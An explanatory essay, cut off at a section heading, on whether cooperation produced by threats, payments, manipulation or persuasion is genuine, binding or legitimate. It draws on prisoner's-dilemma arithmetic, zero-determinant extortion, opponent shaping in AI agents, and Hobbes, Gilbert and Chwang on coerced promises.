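# Autonomy and cooperation under influence: how autonomy retention is defined, and whether cooperation can be legitimate without it

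## The question and the terms it turns on

In moral and political philosophy, an agent is autonomous when it governs its choices by its own judgement and values. Much cooperation results from threats, payments, warnings or arguments, and philosophers have long disputed what such cooperation is worth when the cooperators lose some of their autonomy. Computer scientists have recently begun to quantify this loss. Autonomy retention is how much of its autonomy an agent keeps under an influence, and some studies score it from 0 to 1. In one such study, *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated a population influenced by a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and asked whether a high rate of cooperation was genuine or only hid a loss of autonomy.

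For example, a coordinator might want an agent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Other payoffs work too, as long as a player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. The values used here are the conventional ones, according to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, and Robert Axelrod used them in the computer tournament to which he invited scientists in 1979. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker later supplied the story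 of two prisoners who can each confess or keep silent.

The agent does better by defecting whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The other player can reason the same way. Both then defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The coordinator has six ways of changing the agent's mind, or at least its move:

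- (a) show the agent true evidence that its neighbours reciprocate;
- (b) raise a false alarm, say an invented warning that the whole group will collapse unless everyone cooperates;
- (c) threaten the agent with a fine of 3 for defecting;
- (d) offer the agent a payment for cooperating;
- (e) enforce a rule that the agents voted for;
- (f) repeat an honest message until the agent gives in.

The effect of the fine is a matter of arithmetic. Call it *f*. Against a cooperator, defecting now brings 5 − *f* and cooperating still brings 3, so cooperating is better once *f* exceeds 2. Against a defector, defecting brings 1 − *f* and cooperating 0, so there anything above 1 is enough. A fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. (A fine between 1 and 2 has an odder effect: the agent then does best by doing the opposite of what the other player does.)

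A payment of 3 for cooperating can have the same effect as a fine of 3 for defecting. The agent's payoffs under each are as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention: agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| No intervention: agent defects | 5 | 1 |
| Fine of 3: agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Fine of 3: agent defects | 2 | −2 |
| Payment of 3: agent cooperates | 6 | 3 |
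| Payment of 3: agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Under both the fine and the payment, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting if the other player cooperates, and 2 points more if the other player defects. An agent that considers only which move earns more points will make the same choice in both cases, and an observer who records only moves could not tell the cases apart. But the agent ends up with 3 fewer points under the fine than under the payment, whichever moves the players make.

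True evidence about the neighbours gives a self-interested agent no reason to cooperate in a single round, because defecting scores more even against cooperators. But it can give the agent a good reason to cooperate if the game goes on for long enough. Suppose the evidence shows that a neighbour starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move. An agent that always defects scores 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while an agent that always cooperates scores 3 in every round. Both have 6 points after two rounds, and the cooperator is ahead from the third round on.

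### Autonomy and the kinds of influence

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines autonomy at its simplest as governing oneself and acting on considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. This involves both independence from manipulation by others and the capacity to rule oneself, though philosophers disagree about what each requires. Most writers distinguish autonomy, which concerns whether one's desires are one's own, from freedom, which concerns whether one can act on them. For example, a prisoner who wants to go home has very little freedom, but her desire may still be entirely her own.

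A person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one matter, like an addicted smoker who runs the rest of her life but cannot control her smoking. The question about the coordinator is also local, because it concerns how far the agent still governs itself in the one choice the coordinator is trying to influence.

Engineers use the word differently. In robotics, autonomy is roughly the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* builds on that definition and defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels range from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it. In this sense, a program that runs calculations in the background without supervision has a great deal of autonomy, whether or not it has values of its own. An apprentice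 who must ask before every cut has little, even if he thinks for himself about each one. If the coordinator's false alarm works, the agent runs with as little supervision as before, but it may have lost some of its self-government. Autonomy retention belongs with this philosophical sense, since de Curtò and de Zarzà treat it as a measure of how much self-determination their simulated agents keep.

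Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they do not. Writers on the subject also count physical force, but an agent who is dragged to the spot has made no choice to examine. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a situation to compare with, which philosophers call the baseline. If the coordinator would otherwise have left the agent alone, the fine is a threat and the payment is an offer, even though both change the agent's incentives by the same amount. Philosophers still dispute whether a threat has to be wrongful in order to coerce, and whether some offers also coerce.

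Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving them true and relevant reasons that they can assess and reject. Showing the agent evidence about its neighbours is the clear case among the six methods, because the agent can check the evidence and still defect.

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor honest reason-giving, and accounts differ on what makes it so. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds that philosophers still lack a wide theory of manipulation, and places it among rational persuasion, deception and coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with ten examples of manipulative tactics, including exaggerating the advantages of a choice, heightening a fear and continual nagging. The coordinator's false alarm is a lie that plays on fear, so almost any account would count it as manipulation. The repeated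 message is harder to classify because its content is true and its purpose is obvious. If the coordinator manipulates the agent by repeating it, the reason must be that holding out becomes tiresome.

Pressure is a useful general term for influence suspected of reducing autonomy, whether it works by threat, deception, exploitation or sheer insistence. The term leaves open whether the influence actually reduces autonomy. This matters for cases like the rule that the agents voted for, which may also be backed by a fine even though the agents chose it themselves.

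### Four questions about the same fine

People who ask whether cooperation under pressure is "real" often have more than one question in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart.

Whether the fined agent is cooperating at all may depend on which sense of cooperation is meant. Behavioural cooperation is acting in a way that benefits others, usually at some loss to the agent, whatever the motive or cause. The fined agent cooperates in this sense, since its cooperating adds 3 points to the score of a partner who cooperates and 4 to the score of one who defects. Genuine cooperation is the fuller, everyday sense, which some hold that coercion or exploitation excludes.

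John Searle's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, shows what the fuller sense might add. People scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, a dance company makes the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle attributes the difference to what they intend. In a shared intention, two or more agents intend to do something together, and their plans fit one another. On Michael Bratman's account, each must also intend that the plans mesh. An agent that cooperates only to escape the fine is somewhat like someone running from the rain, because it needs no intention about what the two players do together. But an agent under threat can still have such an intention, and may also want the joint result.

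An agreement is binding if it gives its parties some obligation to keep it. Suppose the agent, facing the fine, cooperates for three rounds, and the coordinator then loses the power to collect. If the agent never promised anything and only calculated that cooperating was better than being fined, there is no agreement to keep, however steadily it cooperated. If it promised to cooperate for ten rounds, whether it still owes the other seven depends largely on the threat. Coercion ordinarily invalidates consent, but Kiener also points out that a threat can count as coercion for one purpose and not for another. Threatening to break someone's window unless she agrees to a contract may wrongfully interfere with her, yet be too slight a threat to invalidate her consent, partly because she could demand compensation for the window.

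An arrangement is legitimate if those who run it are morally entitled to bring it about and uphold it. A fine of 3 that the coordinator imposes on its own produces the same payoffs in every cell as a fine of 3 under a rule that the agents voted for. The two may still differ in legitimacy because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, institutions and laws that everyone establishes together have a different status from those that one person dictates. A vote does not settle whether the fine is legitimate, though, since the agent may have voted against the rule. The encyclopedia also describes an older justification for enforcement, the traditional view of coercion, on which the state may punish people who break agreements because doing so makes private cooperation possible.

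Whether the arrangement is good on balance depends on everything it brings about, including any loss of autonomy. Even if we consider only the payoffs, the answer depends on whom the coordinator fines. If the coordinator fines both players for defecting, both cooperate and each player's payoff rises from 1 to 3. If the coordinator fines only the agent, the agent cooperates but the other player still does best by defecting. The other player's payoff then rises from 1 to 5, and the total rises from 2 to 5, but the agent, whom the coordinator set out to influence, drops from 1 to 0.

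The answers can also differ within a single case. Suppose a coordinator with no authority imposes a fine for defection on both players, who have promised nothing. They cooperate in the behavioural sense, but whether they cooperate in the fuller sense depends on their intentions. No agreement binds them once the fine is gone. The coordinator had no right to impose it, yet each player is 2 points better off. Now suppose the players vote for the rule and promise to keep it, but policing it takes 5 points a round from their joint total. The arrangement has a far better claim to be legitimate, and their promises have a better claim to bind. But their total falls from 6 points to 1, which is less than the 2 they would have had from joint defection.

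Five views bear on such cases. They partly answer different questions, so a person could hold several of them at once. The first is that cooperation is a pattern of behaviour, so an agent's autonomy has no bearing on whether it cooperates. The second is that an agreement can bind the parties even if they made it under pressure. The third is that pressure can be justified, so an arrangement can be legitimate even if some people comply only to avoid a penalty. The fourth, which contradicts the first, is that coercion and exploitation rule out cooperation in the proper sense of the word. The fifth comes from De Curtò and de Zarzà, whose Ethical Cooperation Score multiplies autonomy by the rate of cooperation, the truthfulness of messages and fairness between groups, so the score falls in proportion to the autonomy lost.

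## Cooperation as a pattern of behaviour

Evolutionary biologists study cooperation among bacteria, plants and insects as well as people, and they define it without mentioning what the cooperators want. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), which aims to clarify the field's terms, defines cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. It measures benefits and costs by the number of offspring an individual produces over its lifetime.

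The second condition excludes accidental benefits. An elephant's dung benefits the dung beetle, but the elephant would produce it anyway, so West and colleagues don't count this as cooperation. They also don't count two species of bacteria that just feed on each other's waste. They would if one species evolved to produce more waste because this helped the other, which then gave more back. The definition therefore depends on a behaviour's causes as well as the behaviour itself, but the relevant causes are effects on reproduction, not states of mind. It includes both altruism, which leaves the actor with fewer offspring, and behaviour that benefits both parties.

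Motives help explain how a behaviour works. West and colleagues follow the biologist Niko Tinbergen in treating this as a separate question from why the behaviour evolved. Black-headed gulls remove eggshells from their nests because they respond to light, frilly-edged, egg-coloured objects. The behaviour evolved because it helps hide their chicks from predators. Similarly, people may punish cheats because it gives them satisfaction, but a biologist still has to explain why brains evolved to find punishment satisfying. Psychologists define altruism by its motives, which West and colleagues treat as a different use of the word.

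Researchers on human cooperation often use a simpler definition. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* defines cooperation as accepting a loss to give someone else a larger benefit. The prisoner's dilemma above fits this definition, since the partner always gains more from the agent's cooperation than the agent loses. The coordinator's fine causes a small difficulty, because an agent who faces it no longer loses anything by cooperating. We therefore have to measure the loss without the fine, or any incentive strong enough to make agents cooperate would mean that their behaviour no longer counted as cooperation.

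The best reason to leave autonomy out of the definition of cooperation is that researchers want to find out what makes individuals cooperate, and force may be one of the answers. If coerced cooperation did not count, researchers could not discover that coercion produces cooperation. A behavioural definition also lets them compare a plant, a person and a computer program without first deciding which of them has a will of its own. The recipient benefits whether or not the cooperator was coerced.

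### Enforcement in nature

Cooperation often seems to depend on force. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) argue in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* that cooperation at every level of life, from genes in a genome to animals in a society, often relies on mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour, many of them hard to detect. Their examples include the ways genomes suppress transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome.

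Legumes cooperate with rhizobia, bacteria that live in nodules on the plants' roots. The bacteria convert nitrogen into a form that the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with nutrients. According to *Sharing the sandbox*, a review of bacterial cooperation, the plant gives less oxygen and fewer nutrients to bacteria that contribute too little nitrogen. The review describes these sanctions as a kind of policing, a term that also covers direct harm to cheats. West and colleagues list other cases in which punishment may stabilise cooperation, including ants, bees and wasps, naked mole-rats, cleaner fish, and yucca plants with the moths that pollinate them.

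All of this is cooperation under the biological definition. A rhizobium that fixes nitrogen benefits its host, and selection favours nitrogen fixation because the host responds to the benefit. Some biologists have wanted to separate mutual benefit from forced cooperation. West and colleagues object that punishment and policing would then be hard to classify, since they involve force but can leave both parties better off in the long run.

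However, whether an individual is "better off" depends on the comparison. A bacterium may do better by fixing nitrogen than by being cut off, and still do worse than it would with a host that never cut bacteria off. The coordinator's fine works the same way. Once it is in place, the agent does better by cooperating, but if the other agent defects, it still ends up worse off than it would without the fine. A biologist who classes enforced behaviour as mutually beneficial is comparing the options available under enforcement, which does not show that the enforcement itself benefits the individual subject to it.

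Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted that enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation, but found the term "enforcement" problematic and thought Ågren and colleagues should have distinguished influence by helping from influence by harming. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected both points in a published reply. They may be right to group helping and harming together when explaining why a behaviour spreads, since a payment and a fine can change an agent's incentives equally. The distinction matters more for assessing how the agent fares.

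Punishment doesn't always serve cooperation. *Sanctions as honest signals*, a study of how sanctioning institutions evolve, reports the suspicion that individuals who punish their peers may mainly be establishing dominance over them. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, point out that an enforcer strong enough to punish defectors may also be strong enough to take resources from its clients and provide nothing in return. In their model, enforcers can prevent this by keeping track of each other's reputations and sanctioning those who fail to punish defectors.

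### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can do this even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, without any power to fine. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that give one player a fixed, larger share of the gains from cooperation. They call such strategies extortionate. The extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the last round. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection score of 1 is three times the other player's.

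One strategy with this factor is as follows.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | (Extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column treats cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extortioner goes from 1 to an average of 11/13, a drop of 2/13 or 4/26. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling for ever. But the last column is always 26 times the third, so it must average out to zero as well. The extortioner's average gain over 1 is therefore three times the other player's, whatever the other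 player does. (Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants, which is why the wider class to which these strategies belongs has the name "zero-determinant".)

Suppose the other player always cooperates. Only the first and third rows can then occur. If the extortioner cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, *x* must satisfy

*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 7/11. The extortioner gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the remaining 4/11, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The other player gets 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, which is the promised ratio of 3 to 1. The extortioner has done better than the 3 it would get from steady mutual cooperation.

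The other player still can't do better by defecting.

| The other player's strategy | Rounds in which the extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's average score | Other player's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate at random, half the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, does no better here than always defecting. The extortioner eventually defects twice in a row. Tit for tat responds to the first defection by defecting, and both players defect from then on.

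The other player can do no better than to cooperate in every round. Let *a* be the share of rounds in which both cooperate and *b* the share in which only the extortioner does. Given the averages in the first table, the other player must cooperate alone in (4*a* + 13*b*)/7 of the rounds, so its average payoff exceeds 1 by (10*a* + 15*b*)/7. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so 11*a* + 20*b* cannot exceed 7. Within that limit, raising *a* adds 10 to 10*a* + 15*b* for every 11 it uses, while raising *b* adds only 15 for every 20. The payoff is therefore highest when *b* = 0 and *a* = 7/11, and the other player cooperates alone in the remaining 4/11 of the rounds, so it never defects.

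A player that simply adjusts its strategy to raise its own score will tend to end up giving an extortioner the maximum score. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extortioner with a factor of 5. They varied how easily the player could change each part of its strategy, and every time the extortioner ended up with its maximum, about 3.94, while the player got about 1.59. They had no proof that this must always happen, but a much larger number of trials went the same way. As the factor grows, the other player's best score falls towards 1 and it has less and less reason to cooperate, which limits how much the extortioner can demand.

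A player who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", refusing achieves nothing. Later experiments tested how people respond to extortioners.

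Extortion may not last in an evolving population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. Extortion is more likely to last when the two players come from separate populations. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) gives the example of a host species that could use extortion to enslave the organisms living inside it. A host that punishes cheats and a host that extorts could both end up with partners that cooperate steadily.

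### Influence scored by the cooperation it produces

Press and Dyson also found strategies that hold the other player's average score at any chosen value between 1 and 3, whatever that player does. A player could slowly change the chosen value to reward any habit it liked in the other's last thousand moves, and so guide what the other learns. Machine-learning researchers later built agents that do something similar, an approach they call opponent shaping.

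*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, introduced an early method. An ordinary learner adjusts its own strategy, *θ*₁, to increase its expected score, *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), as if the other's strategy, *θ*₂, would stay the same. Foerster's learner instead adjusts *θ*₁ to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ is the learning step it predicts the other will take next. Since that step depends partly on *θ*₁, the learner can choose a strategy that teaches the other to behave in ways that benefit the learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners tended to end up defecting, while pairs of Foerster's learners mostly learned to cooperate through something like tit for tat.

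More recent work applies the idea to whole populations. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) modelled a social network in which individuals imitate others according to their payoffs. Bots scattered through the network give one payoff to neighbours who cooperate and another to neighbours who defect. The study measured the long-run share of ordinary individuals who cooperate. In the main simulations, this share was highest when roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the nodes were bots. With too few bots, defectors exploit the cooperators, and with too many, cooperators cannot form clusters.

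Even bots that gave everyone a payoff of zero helped cooperation, because they reduced contact between cooperators and defectors. For the payoffs that Fu and colleagues simulated, their formulas imply that cooperation gains an advantage over defection once about 5 per cent of the nodes are bots that reward cooperation, or about 17 per cent are bots that give nothing. The model applies the same measure to both kinds of influence, although they are very different. Fu and colleagues remark that people keep their autonomy and respond strategically when someone tries to steer them, but the individuals in the model only imitate, so they have no autonomy to measure.

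In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied influence by argument. In each of ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, teams of five language-model agents discussed whether to cooperate with another team and then took a majority vote. The researchers trained one agent, called a seed, on cooperative arguments produced by a larger model. Adding one seed to four unmodified agents raised the share of rounds in which the team cooperated from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent.

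When the seed could only announce its vote, the figure was 38 per cent. Some of the effect therefore came from the seed's vote or example, but more came from its arguments. Part of the effect also remained after seeds were removed. In teams that had reached full cooperation, replacing three seeds with unmodified agents lowered the rate only to 82.5 per cent.

Arguments for defection also spread. In a population of agents running another model, one seed agent trained to argue for defecting cut cooperation from 62 to 13 per cent. This makes it hard to take a changed vote as a sign that an agent recognised a good argument. The agents may have weighed the reasons or may just have been easy to persuade, and the cooperation rate is consistent with either.

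Another weakness of the scoring is that exploitation can improve the results. If both teams defect, each gets −3. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets −6. Suppose a seed persuades its team to start cooperating with a team that always defects. Its own team, now exploited, drops from −3 to −6, while the opponents rise from −3 to 6. The cooperation rate goes up, and so does the two teams' combined score, which Hsing and colleagues also report. This is more than a remote possibility, because the researchers selected training examples that favoured cooperation however the opponent behaved and removed those that relied on retaliation. Cooperative norms can also be harmful, as when companies agree to fix prices, and the researchers acknowledge that spreading cooperation is not good in itself in such cases.

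### The victim and the willing partner

Two players could each face the extortioner with factor 3, cooperate in every round and average 1.91, but for different reasons. One has tried everything else and found that nothing scores higher than cooperating. The other is fond of the extortioner and would cooperate on any terms. A definition based only on how often they cooperate treats them alike, though one is a victim of extortion and the other a willing partner. A critic may reasonably say that such a definition misses something important about cooperation.

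Part of this objection concerns the cooperation rate, which is only one fact about behaviour. The extortioner and its victim together make cooperative moves 9/11 of the time, or 82 per cent. Two careless but fair players who each cooperate at random 9/11 of the time have the same joint rate, but each averages about 2.79, so the payoffs distinguish the two pairs even though the rate does not. A 2024 study, *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise treats extortion as a matter of the unequal payoffs that a strategy enforces. The players may also be able to detect extortion, since *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that repeated play gives each of them enough data to estimate the other's strategy.

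The victim and the willing partner receive identical payoffs, so payoffs can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, an observer would have to change the situation, for example by replacing the extortioner with a player who always cooperates. The victim would learn to defect and collect 5 a round, while the willing partner would keep cooperating. This is still evidence about behaviour, but it is about what the players would do in a different situation, so no record of the original game contains it.

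Defenders of the behavioural definition can also reply that moral assessment is a separate step. They can say that the victim cooperated and that the extortioner wronged it, just as a payment can also be a bribe. Those who hold that coercion excludes cooperation would still need another word for what the extortioner obtained, because it gets its 3.73 only when the victim's moves benefit it just as a willing partner's would.

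This seems a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't justify using the cooperation rate as a target. A biologist can find that sanctions keep rhizobia cooperating without approving of the sanctions. Someone who trains or selects agents for how much cooperation they produce has already decided which influences to favour, and an assessment afterwards may come too late to change them. If the coordinator aims only to maximise how often the agent cooperates, it has no reason to prefer true evidence to a false alarm that works slightly better.

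## Agreements made under pressure can still bind

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes and Margaret Gilbert, a contemporary philosopher who writes about agreements and social groups, hold for different reasons that an agreement made under threat can still bind. Suppose an agent promises ten rounds of cooperation under threat of a fine, and the coordinator can no longer collect the fine after three. Both philosophers would say the agent can still owe the last seven rounds, though many people would disagree.

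### Hobbes on promises made from fear

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that covenants made out of fear are binding in the condition of mere nature, his term for life without a government. A covenant is a contract in which at least one party is to perform later and the other trusts them to do it. He holds that someone who promises an enemy a ransom in return for his life must pay it, because one side gets money, the other gets to live, and without a government, no law forbids the payment. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace because he fears a stronger one must also keep to it. Even under a government, someone who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law releases him.

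Hobbes thinks fear doesn't invalidate these promises, because people who act from fear still act willingly. His example, in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, is a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear his ship will sink. The man could have refused, so he acted freely. Making a covenant is also an act of will, the last step in a deliberation, and a prisoner who weighs death against a ransom has deliberated.

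The prisoner can't later cite the same fear as a reason not to pay, because a fear that didn't stop someone from promising shouldn't excuse him from performing. Hobbes lets fear cancel a covenant only if the fear comes from something new, such as a sign that the other party won't perform.

In Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes also argues that if fear made covenants void, nobody would have an obligation to obey any government, which he considers absurd. People set up a ruler because they fear each other, and they submit to a conqueror because they fear him. But someone who thinks the duty to obey a government doesn't come from a covenant, or who doubts that the duty exists, can accept that these covenants are void.

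Hobbes thinks a captive acquires an obligation to his captor only when he promises to serve and the captor trusts him with his bodily liberty. Force alone creates no obligation, so a captive in chains owes his captor nothing, even if he works for him, and may escape. Hobbes also holds that nobody can give up the right to resist violence, since people make covenants to protect themselves.

### Gilbert's argument from joint commitment

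In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) argues that coerced agreements can bind, without relying on a state of nature. She discusses everyday agreements rather than legal contracts. In her main example, Mike suggests that he walk the dog at three and Jane feed it at five, and Jane says that's fine.

Gilbert thinks such an agreement creates different obligations from an exchange of promises, though philosophers usually treat the agreement as such an exchange. In an ordinary agreement, both obligations begin at the same moment, and if either party breaks the agreement, neither obligation remains. If Mike and Jane had simply exchanged promises, Mike would have had an obligation as soon as he spoke, before Jane had one. Jane would also still have to feed Fido at five if Mike never turned up at three, because his breach would not cancel her promise.

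Her own account goes as follows:

1. An agreement is a joint decision. Mike and Jane together accept that he is to walk Fido and she is to feed him.
2. A joint decision involves a joint commitment. People create one when each expresses willingness to commit jointly with the other, and when it is out in the open between them that they have done so.
3. A joint commitment gives each party an obligation, which lasts until they agree to end it or one of them breaks it.
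4. People can express this willingness under threat. A coerced agreement can therefore meet all the conditions, and it then creates the same kind of obligation as any other.

Gilbert supports the third step by comparing agreements with personal decisions. If Molly decides to have lunch in the factory cafeteria, she has a reason to go there, but she can remove that reason by changing her mind, so we wouldn't call it an obligation. Jane can't free herself from her agreement with Mike by changing her mind. It is a joint commitment, which ends only if both parties agree, so Mike has to release her.

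The fourth step conflicts with the common view that agreements are voluntary by definition. Gilbert thinks this view confuses two senses of "voluntary". Suppose a trickster covers up a contract so that Betty thinks she is giving an autograph. She never decided to sign a contract, so she hasn't agreed to anything. But if someone holds a gun to her head, she may well decide to sign, and mean it. Her signature is involuntary in one important sense, but she has still made the decision an agreement requires.

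Others argue that coerced agreements are not real agreements, because a real agreement always creates a moral obligation and a coerced one does not. Gilbert replies that people normally know when they have made an agreement. If the others were right, people would first have to work out whether the pressure on them was bad enough to cancel a moral obligation, which can be hard to judge. People also say "he forced me to agree" without seeming to contradict themselves.

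The obligation she defends is limited. It is always a reason to keep the agreement, but other reasons can outweigh it. If you have agreed to go to a party and could save a life by staying away, you should stay away, even though you'll be breaking an agreement. If an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still, she may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room.

In other cases the obligation might determine what a person does. In one example, Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. Gilbert accepts that the father may have no moral right to the marriage and no grounds for complaint if Ben backs out. But suppose Ben then has a wonderful evening with Emily and decides he would like to marry her. He now has no reason to break the agreement, and if he is indecisive, the obligation may lead him to go through with the wedding.

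Like Hobbes, Gilbert applies her conclusion to governments. The political philosopher A. J. Simmons argued that people can't genuinely agree to burdensome duties of citizenship if their only alternative is to emigrate. If people can make agreements at gunpoint, they can make them in Simmons's case too, though this doesn't show that many citizens have actually done so.

### Whether a joint commitment gives a reason

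The third step seems the most doubtful. Gilbert shows that Jane can't end the agreement alone, but it doesn't obviously follow that a victim of coercion has any reason to keep such an agreement.

In *A Theory of Political Obligation*, a review of Gilbert's 2006 book of the same name, Lefkowitz doubts that a coerced promise gives someone a reason to keep it. He uses an example from the book in which Jack catches Carol robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert thinks that if Jack calls them anyway, Carol wouldn't be morally justified in rebuking him, but his promise puts her in a position to do so. Lefkowitz agrees that the promise makes some difference. If Fran had also robbed Jack, but without getting a promise from him, it would be bizarre for her to complain that he called the police, whereas we would at least understand Carol's complaint.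 However, he thinks the promise only makes Carol's complaint understandable and gives Jack no reason to keep quiet.

In the book, Gilbert claims that obligations of this kind outweigh inclination and self-interest. This implies that Jack would be irrational to call the police just because it suited him, which Lefkowitz finds implausible, and he seems right. The weaker claim that Jack has some reason to keep quiet, however slight, is harder to refute, but also hard to confirm from a case like his, where the reasons to call the police are so strong that he should do so either way.

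Lefkowitz also finds it odd to say that coerced promises give people genuine reasons if moral reasons always override them. Ben's case suggests that moral reasons don't always override them, since there may be nothing wrong with his marrying Emily.

### Chwang's mail-in mugger

Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, accepts that people can make promises under coercion but denies that these promises have any moral force. He imagines a mugger whose victim has no cash. The mugger forces her at gunpoint to promise to post him some money the next day, by which time he will have left the country for good. Chwang thinks the mugger would be foolish to rely on this promise.

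His main argument is that we value promises because they let people take on obligations by choice. If a mugger could bind his victim to a promise by threatening her with a gun, he would be forcing an obligation on her, which defeats that purpose. Consent similarly lets people give others permission, and coerced consent gives none.

Chwang thinks that a coerced promise has no moral force, and rejects the compromise that it has some force which the wrong of the coercion can outweigh. Suppose Johnny tramples on another child's sandcastle, and his mother points a gun at him and makes him promise to apologise. If he never apologises, he wrongs the other child, but he doesn't commit a further wrong by breaking his promise.

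Gilbert could accept much of this, because she leaves open whether the obligation an agreement creates is moral. But she and Chwang still disagree, because Chwang assumes that once the mugger has gone, the victim typically has no good reason of any kind to send the money.

Chwang also distinguishes coercion by a person from the force of circumstances. A diabetic who urgently needs sugar may have to promise a shopkeeper money for some orange juice, and she should keep that promise, because the shopkeeper didn't threaten her. This distinction weakens Hobbes's example of the ship, because the man throws his goods overboard willingly but the storm doesn't gain a claim to them. Hobbes needs more than the victim's willingness to show that a thief gains a claim to the money.

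Hobbes and Chwang may agree about the ransom, though. Chwang discusses a victorious army that demands a promise of surrender. For Chwang, if the army has no right to destroy the losing side, the demand is a threat and the promise has no moral force. He imagines French citizens reasoning this way about their country's surrender to Nazi Germany. If the army has that right, the demand is an offer to spare the losers, and their promise can bind them. Hobbes holds that in the condition of mere nature everyone has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies. His captor may therefore kill the prisoner, so by Chwang's test the captor's demand for a ransom is an offer. The two clearly disagree about the thief, who has no right to kill his victim.

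The ransom case also suggests a reason to want coerced promises to bind. A captor who can't trust his prisoner's promise might kill him, so the prisoner would benefit from being able to bind himself. Chwang considers a similar objection about whether courts should enforce such promises. He replies that muggers who couldn't rely on them would often walk away, and that enforcing only some of them would encourage muggers to make worse threats. He adds that what the law should enforce is separate from what morality requires. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that a captive has no use for the power to bind himself. Whether that power would save more people than it caused to be taken captive depends on how captors would respond.

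Chwang's second claim is that a coerced promise is poor evidence of what someone will do, because the victim has a reason to say the words whether or not she means them. He would say the coordinator's ten-round promise adds nothing while the coordinator can still collect the fine, because the coordinator is then simply coercing the agent's moves. From the fourth round on, the coordinator has only the promise, and Chwang thinks it would be unwise to rely on it. Gilbert points out that people who believe they have an obligation may act on it, which gives coercers a reason to demand promises. Chwang can agree, since a victim may not share his view that she owes nothing.

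### Duress in contract law

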